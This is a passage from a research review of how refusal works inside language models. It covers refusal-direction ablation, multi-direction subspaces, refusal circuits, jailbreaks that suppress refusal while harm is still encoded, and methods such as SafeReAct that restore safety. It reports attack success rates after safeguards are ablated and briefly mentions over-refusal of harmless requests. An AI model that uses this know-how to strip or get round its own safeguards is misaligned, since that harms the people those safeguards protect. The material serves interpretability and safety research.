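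Ordinary requests are a poor test of hedging in a base model, because its rambling can be mistaken for caution, as may have happened in Nguyen and colleagues' results. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* leaves its pretrained model out of a comparison of refusal rates because the comparison covers only models that follow instructions. Researchers could avoid the problem by giving a base model the opening of a tutorial, a financial guide or a story and counting the warnings in its continuation.

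Mistral 7B is a less direct comparison. Röttger and colleagues tested a version trained to follow instructions, which its developer, the French company Mistral, described as intentionally unmoderated. It still fully refused 23.5 percent of the unsafe prompts and partly refused another 12.5 percent. It fully or partly refused only 1.6 percent of the safe prompts, which used similar vocabulary. A model can therefore be selectively cautious even when its developer has not tried to moderate it.

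About a third of Mistral's answers that contained any refusal were partial refusals, compared with 2 percent of GPT-4's on the same unsafe prompts. Hedging could be common in ablated models for a similar reason, if a weakened tendency to refuse often makes a model object but still answer.

None of this establishes that the caution came from general text. Mistral has not published its training data, and the examples that taught the model to follow instructions may have included refusals. OLMo-3 would make a better test, because counting warnings by genre in the versions saved at each stage of its training would show whether the pattern was present before safety training or appeared with it.

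## Whether refusal is one direction or several

The several-directions view could explain why some large ablated models seem more cautious, if the part of refusal that survives ablation grows with model size. This explanation needs separate evidence that several refusal directions exist, that each affects the model's behaviour, and that the ones left after ablation produce hedged answers.

### Angles, subspaces and cones

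Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two after scaling both to length one. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For r = (0.6, 0.8) and s = (1, 0) it is 0.6. Ablating r from s leaves

s − 0.6r = (0.64, −0.48)

which has a length of 0.8. In general, a cosine of c leaves √(1 − c²) of the original length. Even a direction with a cosine of 0.92 to the ablated one, which is almost a duplicate, keeps 39 percent of its length.

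A low cosine between two directions is common in a large space. In 896 dimensions, the size of a very small language model's residual stream, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±1/√896, or ±0.03. Nearly perpendicular directions are therefore easy to find, and it is harder to show that they have any effect on the model.

A subspace consists of all weighted sums of a set of directions. Two directions span a plane, and five can span a five-dimensional subspace. Ablating a subspace removes all activity within it. A cone is the part of a subspace made up of sums whose weights are all positive or zero.

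### Many directions that each switch refusal off

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of by subtracting averages. They required that adding more of the direction make refusal steadily more likely, and that ablating it make the model answer harmful requests without changing its behaviour on harmless ones.

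They tested seven models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Ablating one of their directions reduced refusal about as well as ablating r, the usual difference between averages, and did less damage elsewhere. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell about 40 percent less on average. r therefore seems to include some activity that has little to do with refusal.

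The search also found cones in which every direction meets the two conditions, so these models have a range of refusal directions. Wollschläger and colleagues then asked whether any of these directions work independently. Ablating one direction can change another even when the two are at right angles, because later layers can mix their signals. They therefore used a stricter test, in which ablating either direction must leave the other's activity unchanged through the layers, and they report several refusal directions that pass it.

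These results support the claim that several directions exist, but they don't imply that ablation leaves much refusal behind. By definition, ablating any one direction in the cone makes the model answer harmful requests. For refusal to survive, at least some of the directions would have to keep producing it after another was ablated.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

The eleven directions that Joad and colleagues computed for different kinds of refusal fell into two groups, one for content the model should not provide and one for requests it could not sensibly answer. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for hate speech and for help with crime had a cosine similarity of 0.92, but the crime direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.40 with the one for incomplete requests.

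Sampling error does not explain these differences. The team repeatedly drew new sets of 32 refused and 32 answered requests from the same category and recomputed the direction. Pairs of directions from the same category had an average cosine of at least 0.95, well above most of the cosines between categories.

Adding any of the eleven directions made the models refuse more often, and the choice of direction mainly affected how they worded the refusal. This effect on wording was clearest in Gemma. When the team added the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, the model cited its own limitations in every refusal in a sample of 25, even though the requests were harmful. Asked how to steal from an old lady, it answered that it was an AI and was incapable of stealing. The effect was weaker in Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B, where the same direction mostly produced ordinary safety refusals.

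To explain why different directions have such similar effects, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which express a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features that best distinguished refused requests from answered ones. Any two lists shared between 731 and 977 features. They describe this as a common core of refusal features, with a smaller set of specialised features that shape the style of refusal.

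The core is probably smaller than the paper reports. The paper states that between 878 and 893 features, depending on the layer, appear in all eleven lists. But some pairs of lists share fewer than 800 features, and any feature in all eleven lists must also be in both lists of every pair. Lists of 1,000 may also include many features that barely distinguish the two kinds of request, which would inflate the overlap.

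Ablating the directions gave less uniform results than adding them. In Gemma, ablating any one of the eleven directions removed at most about 14 percent of refusals across all the categories, although adding any one could induce refusal in almost every case. In Qwen, the share removed ranged from about 1 percent to well over half. A direction can therefore be enough to cause refusal without being necessary for it.

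In the paper's main table, a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven categories also removes 87 percent of refusals in Qwen, 70 percent in Llama and 81 percent in Gemma. The appendix lists those figures under different mixtures, and gives averages of 35, 38 and 46 percent for the mixture of all eleven. Some single directions did remove most refusals across categories, which supports the idea of a shared component, but the evidence is less consistent than the main table suggests.

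After ablation of a direction derived from safety prompts, most of Gemma's remaining refusals were not safety behaviour. The model still refused 34 to 45 percent of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable, beyond its abilities or addressed to it as if it were a person. Refusing such a request, for example a question about why it hit someone, does not withhold anything dangerous. In the harmful categories, Gemma refused at most 15 percent of requests, and in three of those categories it refused none.

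### Removing one, three and five directions

*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) provides the best evidence that models can still refuse harmful requests after ablation. Winninger ablated increasing numbers of directions in four sizes of Qwen3, whose models write out their reasoning before answering, and in Qwen2.5 7B, which does not. An attack counted as successful only if the model agreed to help and supplied harmful information. The table gives the success rates on HarmBench requests. The "Difference of averages" column uses the single direction defined by Arditi and colleagues, and the last three columns use Winninger's method.

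| Model | Before ablation | Difference of averages | One direction | Three directions | Five directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% | 65% | 77% | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 80% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 51% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 7% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Winninger concludes that ablating one direction is enough in the smaller models but not at 8B or above, and that Qwen3 8B needs at least three directions ablated for more than 50 percent of attacks to succeed. He did not test two, so two could be enough. His conclusion also somewhat overstates the result for the 4B model, where nearly half of the attacks still failed after he ablated one direction.

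In the 8B model, the extra directions contribute to refusal. Ablating one direction left 80 percent of attacks unsuccessful, and ablating two more reduced that to 38 percent. General damage to the model is an unlikely cause, because ablating up to ten random directions had no effect on refusal in the 8B and 14B models. In the 1.7B model, however, ablating random directions raised attack success from 22 to 45 percent, so part of that model's high score may have come from such damage.

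However, the extra directions failed the opposite test, which involved adding directions to the 8B model's activations. The main direction made the model refuse harmless requests. The next one caused some refusals but soon turned the output into nonsense, and the remaining three had little or no effect. These extra directions may support refusal indirectly, for example by carrying information the model needs to judge a request. Winninger also says that a mistake in his implementation could explain the mismatch between the two tests.

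The 14B result is harder to interpret. Success rose only from 17 to 19 percent when five directions were ablated instead of three. One would expect a larger increase if refusal in larger models simply occupied more dimensions. The 14B model may use many more than five. It is equally possible that the method found the wrong directions, and Winninger reports an unexplained drop in the model's score on a general knowledge test, which he suggests may reflect a limitation of the method.

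The count also depends on how researchers choose the directions, so a claim like "refusal has three dimensions in this model" describes the method as well as the model. When Winninger tried Wollschläger and colleagues' cone search on Qwen3 8B, going from one direction to five raised success only from 23 to 34 percent. With his own method, the same change raised it from 20 to 73 percent. The difference makes sense because the cone search looks for directions that all have the same effect, so removing a second one adds little.

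### Size, reasoning or grading

Earlier experiments had removed most refusal from much larger models using a single direction. Arditi and colleagues reached an attack success rate of nearly 80 percent on the original Qwen 72B, which is nine times the size of Qwen3 8B, so size alone cannot explain Winninger's results.

Winninger's comparison across Qwen generations suggests a different cause. Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B are almost the same size and were given the same test, yet ablating one direction had a 77 percent success rate in Qwen2.5 and 20 percent in Qwen3. One difference is that Qwen3 reasons before it answers. Winninger computed his directions from activations at the end of the request, but a reasoning model's refusal may be determined only after it has written thousands of tokens. He cites earlier work suggesting that such models detect harm during their reasoning but trigger the refusal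 near the end. An edit based on the request alone could easily miss part of that process.

The two generations also differ in their training data and safety training, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. Reasoning alone also cannot explain the decline from 1.7B to 14B, since all four Qwen3 models reason. The effect of reasoning may depend on size, if larger models are better at identifying harmful requests as they reason. Testing each Qwen3 model with reasoning switched on and off would help separate the effects of size and reasoning.

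The apparent effect of size may also be partly due to one unusual model, Qwen3-14B. Hadetskyi and colleagues, who made a different edit to many of the same models, also found it resistant, but their edit removed more refusal from the 32B version than from the 14B one. If Qwen3-14B is an exception, the trend in Winninger's table depends largely on the three smaller models.

Grading is a less likely explanation. Winninger used two language models as graders, one lenient and one strict, and they agreed on 84 percent of answers. The success rates from the two graders could therefore differ by at most 16 points on average, far less than the 57-point gap between Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B. Weak answers from small models should also make the decline with size look smaller than it is, because they would count as failed attacks. Winninger gives the example of a one-billion-parameter model that agreed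 to hack a bank but wrote a useless joke script.

Strict grading makes his results hard to compare with studies that count any non-refusal as a success. It also doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure, so the 80 percent of attacks that failed on Qwen3 8B after the first ablation could include refusals, general advice and incompetent attempts in unknown proportions.

### Failure-First's four directions

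Failure-First bases its explanation of hedging on four directions that it measured in Qwen2.5-0.5B. It used 20 harmful prompts: three about weapons, four about fraud, four about intrusion and nine about cyber offences. The cosines between the directions ranged from 0.02 to 0.25, averaging 0.132, and a measure called "cone dimensionality" was 3.96. Failure-First concludes that refusal in this model has about four distinct directions.

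Failure-First's value of 3.96 could hardly have come out differently. Four directions can span at most four dimensions, so the measure could not exceed 4, and ten categories might well have produced a value close to 10. Failure-First doesn't state its formula, but effective rank, a standard measure of how evenly a set of directions spreads over the dimensions they span, gives the same value when applied to the six published cosines.

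If Failure-First did use effective rank, the score could also be high for directions that overlap heavily. Four directions with cosines of 0.5 between every pair would score 3.7, and four near-duplicates with cosines of 0.9 would score 2.7.

Failure-First also reports that dimensionality fell from 3.96 in the earliest layers to 3.82 in later ones. This drop is larger than it looks, because under the effective-rank formula a score of 3.82 corresponds to cosines of about 0.4 between every pair of directions, three times the headline average. The headline cosines match the 3.96 score from the earliest layers, where activations still mostly reflect the words of the prompt. Prompts about weapons and prompts about fraud use different words, so their directions would differ in those layers even if the model had no safety training.

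The small samples add to the doubt. Suppose that all four categories really shared one direction. Each estimate of it would still be slightly off, because the few prompts behind it vary, and errors in different estimates point in different ways. If the shared signal has length one and a single prompt's activation typically strays from the average by a squared distance v, two estimates from n harmful prompts each will have a cosine of roughly

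1 / (1 + v/n)

This assumes that the errors are unrelated and that both estimates use the same harmless prompts, whose error they therefore share.

In Joad and colleagues' repeated samples, independent estimates from 32 refused and 32 answered requests had a cosine of 0.95, which implies a v of about 0.84. With four prompts per category, the expected cosine would be 1 / (1 + 0.84/4), or 0.83. Small samples alone would therefore not lower the cosine to 0.13 in a model whose refusal signal was as clear as Gemma's, because that would require a v about 30 times as large.

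But Qwen2.5-0.5B hardly refuses at all. In a separate test, it refused only one of 20 harmful requests before any intervention. Suppose instead that there was no difference between harmful and harmless prompts for the method to find, and that each category's direction was pure sampling error. If Failure-First compared every category with the same 20 harmless prompts, the error in the harmless average would still make the directions slightly alike. For two categories of four prompts, the expected cosine is

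(1/20) / (1/4 + 1/20) = 0.17

With the actual number of prompts in each of the four categories, the expected average cosine over the six pairs is 0.19, a little above the 0.132 that Failure-First measured. If each category had separate harmless prompts, the expected average would be about zero. Meaningless differences could produce cosines similar to the published ones, so the published cosines are not evidence of four refusal directions.

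Failure-First could check this easily by splitting the nine cyber prompts into two groups and computing a direction from each. If those two directions were no more alike than the cyber and fraud directions, category would not explain the differences between directions.

The project's other experiment on this model also counts against calling these refusal directions. Failure-First computed an overall harmful-minus-harmless direction and added it to the activations at several strengths. At the lowest strength, the model's single refusal disappeared, and at higher strengths the output became gibberish. Adding a direction that controls refusal should have made the model refuse more. Failure-First includes the caveat that the model is at the "capability floor" and that the results may not apply to models above three billion parameters.

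### Removing components instead of directions

Researchers can also ablate parts of the model itself. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched three base models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, for refusal circuits, which are small sets of components that can produce refusals without the rest of the model. They then removed the circuit they found in each model. The table gives the results on HarmBench.

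| Base model | Attack success before removal | Attack success after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48.4% | 91.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.7% | 88.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.1% | 88.1% |

After removal, the models refused at most 0.63 percent of the requests. Removing the same number of random components had a much smaller effect. On a different set of harmful requests, the isolated circuits refused every time, although a circuit that refused everything would get the same score.

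Repeated searches of the same model found different circuits. Their average overlap was 0.26, the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in either circuit. At that overlap, two circuits of equal size would each share about 41 percent of their components with the other. Yu and colleagues infer that the model implements refusal redundantly.

If the circuits were true backups, however, the model should still have refused after one was removed, but it almost never did. The circuits share components that may be essential to all of them, in which case removing one circuit would disable the others. The search also made this result more likely, because it selected each circuit partly so that the model would comply with harmful requests without it.

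These were base models, so the experiment does not show how much refusal a safety-trained model would keep. When the team safety-trained Llama-3-8B, the circuit changed gradually, and after several stages its overlap with the original was about 0.60. Safety training could add the kind of backup the base models lacked.

### From leftover refusal to hedging

Wollschläger and colleagues' cones and the stable differences between Joad and colleagues' categories are good evidence that several refusal directions exist in models with roughly two to 14 billion parameters. The evidence that each direction matters is more mixed, because many of them pass one causal test and fail the other. In the clearest case, Winninger's 8B model, the directions left after one ablation still help to block harmful requests. It is uncertain whether larger models have more of these directions, because Winninger's evidence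 comes from four models in one family and the largest did not respond as expected.

None of these experiments tests whether the leftover directions produce hedging. Winninger's graders decided only whether an attack succeeded, and Joad and colleagues classified answers as refusals or compliance. Yu and colleagues measured refusal and attack success, without a separate category for warnings.

Failure-First's ablated 9B model often hedged but never refused. Winninger's Qwen3 8B may behave differently, because most attacks on it failed outright after one ablation. If those failures were mostly refusals, the directions left in that model were still producing refusals, which in Failure-First's view only the main direction can do.

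Grading the answers from Winninger's experiment more finely would test whether leftover directions produce hedging. If they do, a model that answered a request with warnings after the first ablation should give the same content without warnings once three or five directions have been removed.

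## Whether an ablated model still recognises harm

The directions that survive ablation could still carry information that a request is harmful, even if the model no longer refuses. Testing this requires a measure of recognition that doesn't depend on whether the model refuses. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* provides one by comparing activations at two points in the prompt.

### Harm at the end of the request, refusal just after it

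The researchers first removed the formatting tokens that follow the user's request. Refusal of harmful requests fell from 100 to 85.3 percent in Llama 2 7B, from 98.0 to 81.3 percent in Qwen2 7B, and from 96.0 to 58.9 percent in Llama 3 8B. Part of the refusal therefore seems to develop while the model processes these tokens.

Activations group mainly by harm at the last token of the request and by refusal at the last formatting token. To measure this, the researchers averaged the activations at each position for harmful requests that the model refused, and did the same for harmless requests that it answered. They scored the activation h of any new request by comparing it with the two averages:

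s = cos(h, refused harmful average) − cos(h, answered harmless average)

A positive score means the request looks more like the refused harmful ones. The most informative requests are harmless ones that the model refuses and harmful ones that it accepts. Llama 3 refused a harmless question about how to "strangle" options, a type of financial trade. Refused harmless requests like this had negative average scores at the last token of the request and mostly positive ones at the last formatting token.

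### The reply-inversion experiment

These scores are correlations. Pushing activations along each direction is not enough to separate the two signals, because both pushes can make a model refuse. Llama 3 refused up to 94 percent of harmless requests when their activations were pushed along the harmfulness direction, and up to 100 percent when they were pushed along the refusal direction. Asking the model whether the request could cause harm separates the signals, because registering harm then leads to a "yes" (in this experiment, "Certainly"). The table shows the results for harmless requests, such as how to "kill" the lights in a room.

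| Push on a harmless request | Response to the request alone | Answer about whether it could cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | Helps | "No" |
| Along the harmfulness direction | Often refuses | Tends to change to "Certainly" |
| Along the refusal direction | Usually refuses | Generally stays "No" |

The different answers about harm are causal evidence that the two directions do different things.

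The experiment is limited evidence that ablated models still recognise harm. Pushing against the refusal direction left the model's answer for harmful requests at "Certainly", but it also tended to change "No" to "Certainly" for harmless ones. The push may therefore just make the model less likely to say no to anything. To rule this out, researchers could also ask an ablated model whether a request is safe, so that recognising harm would require a "no".

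Reblitz-Richardson repeated the basic test on other models. Pushing along the harmfulness direction changed 33 percent of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B it changed 23 percent at first, but none in a stricter version of the test that compared these pushes with random ones of the same strength. The causal evidence is therefore stronger for Qwen than for Llama.

### Three ablated models

Reblitz-Richardson also ran the most direct test of what survives ablation, on three chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. Before and after ablation, each model answered a set of harmful requests and made moral judgements about 48 short scenarios. Reblitz-Richardson then trained new probes on the ablated models to see whether moral content could still be read from their activations.

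| Model | Refused before | Refused after | Moral-content probes, before and after | Correct judgements before | Correct judgements after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 57.5% | 0% | 100% | 75.0% | 79.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 0% | 100% | 87.5% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 90.0% | 47.5% | 100% | 75.0% | 60.4% |

In OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5, refusal disappeared and moral judgement barely changed. After ablation, OLMo-3 got two more scenarios right and Qwen2.5 got three fewer. Both changes were within the range that ablating random directions produced. Both models could still use moral information to answer a question, which is better evidence than the probes alone, since those only show that the information was present.

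Llama-3.1 is the exception. After ablation, it still refused nearly half of the harmful requests but got seven fewer scenarios right. Ablating random directions at the same strength left its accuracy at about 75 percent, so general damage doesn't explain the loss. With the ablation at half strength, the model already got four fewer scenarios right, while its refusal rate was still 90 percent.

However, a text can have moral content without describing anything harmful. The moral-content directions come from comparing morally loaded texts with neutral ones. In one illustrative pair, the morally loaded sentence describes a shopper who returns extra change, and the neutral one describes a shopper who counts her change. A probe can therefore separate such texts perfectly without separating harmful requests from harmless ones.

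| Property | Two texts that differ in it | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Moral content | A shopper returns extra change; a shopper counts her change | Still readable in all three models |
| Harmfulness | A request for help with embezzling; a request for help with honest accounts | No probe results in this experiment |
| Disposition to refuse | A request the model refuses; a request it answers | Gone in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5, about half left in Llama-3.1 |

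Moral knowledge and harm recognition also overlap only partly inside the models. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, Reblitz-Richardson found that about 85 percent of the harmfulness direction lay outside the directions for moral content. Finding that an ablated model has kept its moral knowledge therefore makes it more plausible that the model still recognises harm, but does not prove it.

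The perfect probe scores also do not rule out a large weakening of the signal, because the test is easy. Probes for moral content reached 100 percent at all 25 stages of OLMo-3's training that Reblitz-Richardson examined, including early ones.

The outcome also depended on how the direction was removed. When Reblitz-Richardson removed OLMo-3's refusal direction with a narrower edit, refusal rose from 62 to 78 percent. Of 100 harmful requests, the model now refused 33 that it had answered before and answered 17 that it had refused. Its moral judgement again barely changed. Even in the model that best fits the thin-control view, removing the refusal direction does not simply turn refusal off.

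### Refusal as a late and narrow control

The results for OLMo-3 fit Reblitz-Richardson's account of refusal as a thin control that safety training adds to existing moral knowledge. The model's final refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its closest counterpart in the base model.

The control acts at the formatting token just before the answer. In all four models that Reblitz-Richardson examined, activations at this token effectively vary in 8 to 15 dimensions, far fewer than at the tokens of the request. On this account, information about harm affects refusal only if the model carries it from the request to this token.

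The information could still affect the rest of the answer, because later tokens can also draw directly on the request. A model could begin to comply and still add a warning, or stop partway, as Gemma 4 sometimes did after 50 to 100 tokens. Reblitz-Richardson did not test this mechanism.

The evidence that refusal uses only a narrow signal comes from swapping activations between the harmful and harmless requests in 42 matched pairs. The table shows what share of a full swap's effect each partial swap reproduced.

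| Moral directions swapped | Share of the effect on moral judgement | Share of the effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Swapping only the harmfulness direction reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal, more than all 16 moral directions did.

The harmfulness direction still leaves about two-thirds of the effect on refusal unexplained. "Refusal reads harm" is therefore a fair description of which moral information OLMo-3's refusal uses, but it doesn't fully explain why the model refuses. The contrast with judgement is also uncertain. In a related comparison, the difference between the two effects was 0.21, with a 95 percent interval from −0.07 to 0.39. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that settling the question would take about 140 pairs.

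In Llama-3.1, by contrast, the moral directions at a comparable depth reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement, while a single harmfulness direction reproduced 0.59 of the effect on refusal. Llama's refusal therefore appears to use much the same information as its moral judgement, which would explain why ablating one also impaired the other. Its decision to refuse seems to form at an earlier layer than OLMo-3's.

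If this explanation is right, ablation damages recognition of harm least in models whose refusals rely least on that recognition. Three models are too few to establish this, especially since they come from different developers and were trained differently.

### Harm signals in models that answer anyway

Some models answer harmful requests without ablation, and in several of them the harm signal persists. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* used its score at the end of the request, averaged over layers, to classify harmful requests that models had answered. The table gives the percentage still classified as harmful. The first three columns cover jailbreaks that add a string of characters, reword the request persuasively, or place it in a ready-made template.

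| Model | Added string | Persuasion | Template | Other answered harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 41.6% | 100.0% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100.0% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100.0% | 75.0% | 53.5% | 54.6% |

Added strings left the harm signal nearly intact in all three models, so they seem to work mainly by suppressing refusal. Persuasion often also kept the harm from registering in the score. Templates did this almost half the time in Qwen2 but never in the two Llama models.

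The last column shows that in Llama 3 and Qwen2, the score missed more than 40 percent of the harmful requests that the models had answered without a jailbreak. Some of these requests may be hard to classify, since Llama Guard 3, a model trained for the task, also missed more than 40 percent of them. Still, a model that answers a harmful request may have failed to recognise the harm. This matters for Failure-First's results too, because its prompts were jailbreaks, some of which could have weakened recognition in models that had already lost their refusal.

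Researchers can follow a reasoning model's internal signals over thousands of tokens before it answers. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it to each token of the reasoning. In several poorly aligned models, the predicted probability of refusal rose and levelled off about as high as in related, well-aligned models. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer, where fixed markers close the reasoning. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop.

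The drop seems to depend on the reasoning, because cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and led to more refusals. Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Switching off about 3 percent of the heads, chosen because they worked against refusal, reduced attack success to below 10 percent. The models could evidently still refuse, but something near the end of the reasoning was preventing it.

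It is less clear what the probe measured before the drop. All its examples of refusal came from harmful prompts, and its examples of ordinary answers came from everyday conversations, so it could have learned to detect harmful subjects, a disposition to refuse, or both. Detecting the subject alone would not explain the drop, since the subject stays the same, but the high scores earlier in the reasoning could reflect recognition of harm without any tendency to refuse.

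Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured more directly how well harm can be read from two of the same reasoning models. DeepSeek had made them by training existing base models on a stronger model's written reasoning. Tsatsos trained a probe on each base model to separate unsafe from safe prompts, then applied it unchanged to the reasoning model. The measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Harm was about as readable after the reasoning training as before, with AUC going from 0.878 to 0.875 in the 7B model and from 0.908 to 0.897 in the 8B model.

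Reasoning can also change whether a model refuses. When Reblitz-Richardson started GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning with an argument that a harmless request was harmful, the model refused all seven harmless requests tested. When the reasoning started with an argument that a harmful request was harmless, the model answered six of ten harmful requests that it normally refused, and five of ten in a repeat. This test cannot show whether the arguments changed the model's internal assessment of harm or only its response.

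A model can also refuse less often while still recognising harm when nobody is trying to change either behaviour. Some systems save computing time by skipping layers for some tokens. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) found that one such system, FlexiDepth, raised Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers to a set of harmful requests from 8.33 to 41.67 percent. FlexiDepth skips layers only in the second half of the model, so the first half still processes every request in full.

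Li and Harris report that harmful intent was detectable in earlier layers, but running or skipping a single later layer could change whether the answer was safe. Restoring skipped layers made answers safer or less safe depending on which layers were restored, so the amount of computation alone did not determine safety. A general breakdown of the model is also an unlikely explanation, because only 4.17 percent of FlexiDepth's answers to these requests got stuck in repetition. These findings fit the idea that recognition comes before refusal and needs further processing to have any effect.

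### What a probe can establish

The probes separated unsafe from safe prompts with AUCs between 0.878 and 0.931 in Tsatsos's four base models, which had received no safety training. Because probes work this well on models never trained to refuse, a probe's success on an ablated model cannot show that the harm signal still influences the model's answers.

A probe may also respond to alarming words. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, where dangerous-sounding words appear in both safe and unsafe prompts, and they did much better than a classifier that used only the text. They lost much of this advantage on prompts from OR-Bench, which also includes harmless requests written to sound harmful.

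| Base model | AUC on XSTest | AUC on OR-Bench | Harmless but alarming prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – |

The probes flagged at most 3 percent of ordinary instructions, such as a request for health tips, and 59 to 81 percent of the toxic prompts. The OR-Bench prompts included 1,319 harmless and 655 toxic prompts. At the rates Tsatsos found, about 40 to 60 percent of the prompts a probe flagged in this set would be harmless. Some of the apparent recognition of harm is therefore recognition that a request sounds harmful.

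Ablated models may produce warnings in response to alarming words rather than actual harm. If so, a model may warn a novelist about a fictional poisoning and say nothing to someone who describes a real one in neutral language. Prompts that vary alarming wording and actual harm separately would test this.

Ablation may also appear to destroy the harm signal or barely change it, depending on which token researchers probe. Suppose the refusal direction is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at a particular token and layer. Ablating it there makes the two averages identical, so a probe that relies on the difference between them fails. At the end of the request, however, the difference may point in another direction. In Llama 2, the harmfulness direction measured there had a cosine of about 0.1 with the refusal direction, so ablating the refusal direction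 would leave 99.5 percent of the harmfulness direction's length.

Retraining a probe after ablation can overstate how well the model itself still recognises harm. The new probe can use any direction that still separates harmful from harmless requests, including directions that the model's later layers were not trained to use. A probe trained before ablation and left unchanged would better approximate those layers. Comparing the two probes would show whether the information had disappeared or only moved.

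The test can use the probe unchanged without being unreasonably strict. In the reasoning and chat models that Tsatsos studied, further training had rotated the direction from safe to unsafe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees, but the old probes still worked about as well on XSTest. If the old probes failed on an ablated model, that would therefore suggest more than a modest rotation.

### Recognition and model size

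The three ablated models that Reblitz-Richardson probed are too close in size to show whether recognition of harm after ablation depends on scale. The larger GPT-OSS-20B could not help answer this because single-direction ablation failed on it. Ablating one direction reversed only 4 percent of refusals, and ablating another removed 88 percent but only by making the answers incoherent.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also used models of seven and eight billion parameters, and its authors caution that the findings may not hold for larger ones. Among Tsatsos's unablated models, the 32B model had the highest AUC on both sets of prompts. But the 14B model scored below the 8B one on XSTest and flagged more harmless prompts than any of the other three, so results did not improve steadily with size. The four models also differ in family and training, and Tsatsos compressed the largest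 to fit it into memory.

The size range matters because Failure-First found almost no hedging in its ablated 0.8B model but a lot at 9B. Better recognition of harm could explain that difference only if the smaller models recognise harm less well, and none of the models probed here is small enough to check. Probing ablated models of increasing size, starting below one billion parameters, would test this.

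Researchers would then need to strengthen and weaken the harm signal in each ablated model and compare the answers. If warnings became more common as the signal grew, recognition would still be affecting what the model writes. If the model also left out dangerous details, recognition would be preventing some harm. If neither changed, researchers could still read the signal in the model, but it would have no detectable effect on the answers.

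## Whether surviving safety can be made to act again, or built to survive

A probe can find a harm signal that no longer affects the model's answers. Making the model refuse again is a stronger test, because it shows that whatever survived can still change those answers. But the method must not itself teach the model to refuse. Training on thousands of written refusals would make a model refuse even if nothing had survived. Putting a reminder in the prompt or switching off part of the network adds no safety training to the weights, so if either makes the model refuse more, the model already had some means of refusing.

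### Refusal hidden by later training

In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, Li, Si and colleagues (2026) tried both changes on models that had become less safe through further training, not ablation. Most were reasoning models. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, Llama Guard classified 23 to 45 percent of the four main models' answers as harmful.

Three kinds of safety prompt lowered the share of harmful responses from 45 percent to between 23 and 34 percent in one 7B model, and from 33 percent to between 17 and 27 percent in an 8B model. The same prompts also lowered the models' scores on a school mathematics test by 5 to 13 points. The team suspected that reasoning was suppressing refusal, so it switched off the weights that mattered most for reasoning but not for a set of safety examples. This made both models clearly safer, while switching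 off a random fifth of the weights did not.

That improvement may be somewhat inflated, because the team tested the models on the same two sets of harmful requests it had used to develop them. The safety examples came from AdvBench, and the team chose its settings by their results on JailbreakBench.

Switching off reasoning weights is no use to anyone who wants a reasoning model, so Li and colleagues used the altered model as a guide. Their method, SafeReAct, adds a small set of trainable weights to the original. On harmful requests, the training moves the model's activations towards those of the altered copy, which also gets a safety reminder. On reasoning problems, it holds the activations where they were. At step t of T, the training minimises

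α(1 − t/2T) × L_align + α(t/2T) × L_retain

Here L_align and L_retain measure the distance from each target, and α sets the overall strength. Safety gets all the weight at the start, and the two goals have equal weight by the end. This training uses no written refusals.

| Model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Mathematics before | Mathematics after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 45% | 1% | 92% | 91% |
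| OpenThinker 7B | 43% | 0% | 93% | 91% |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 33% | 0% | 88% | 87% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 23% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| R1-distilled 32B | 27% | 3% | – | – |
| QwQ 32B | 23% | 2% | – | – |

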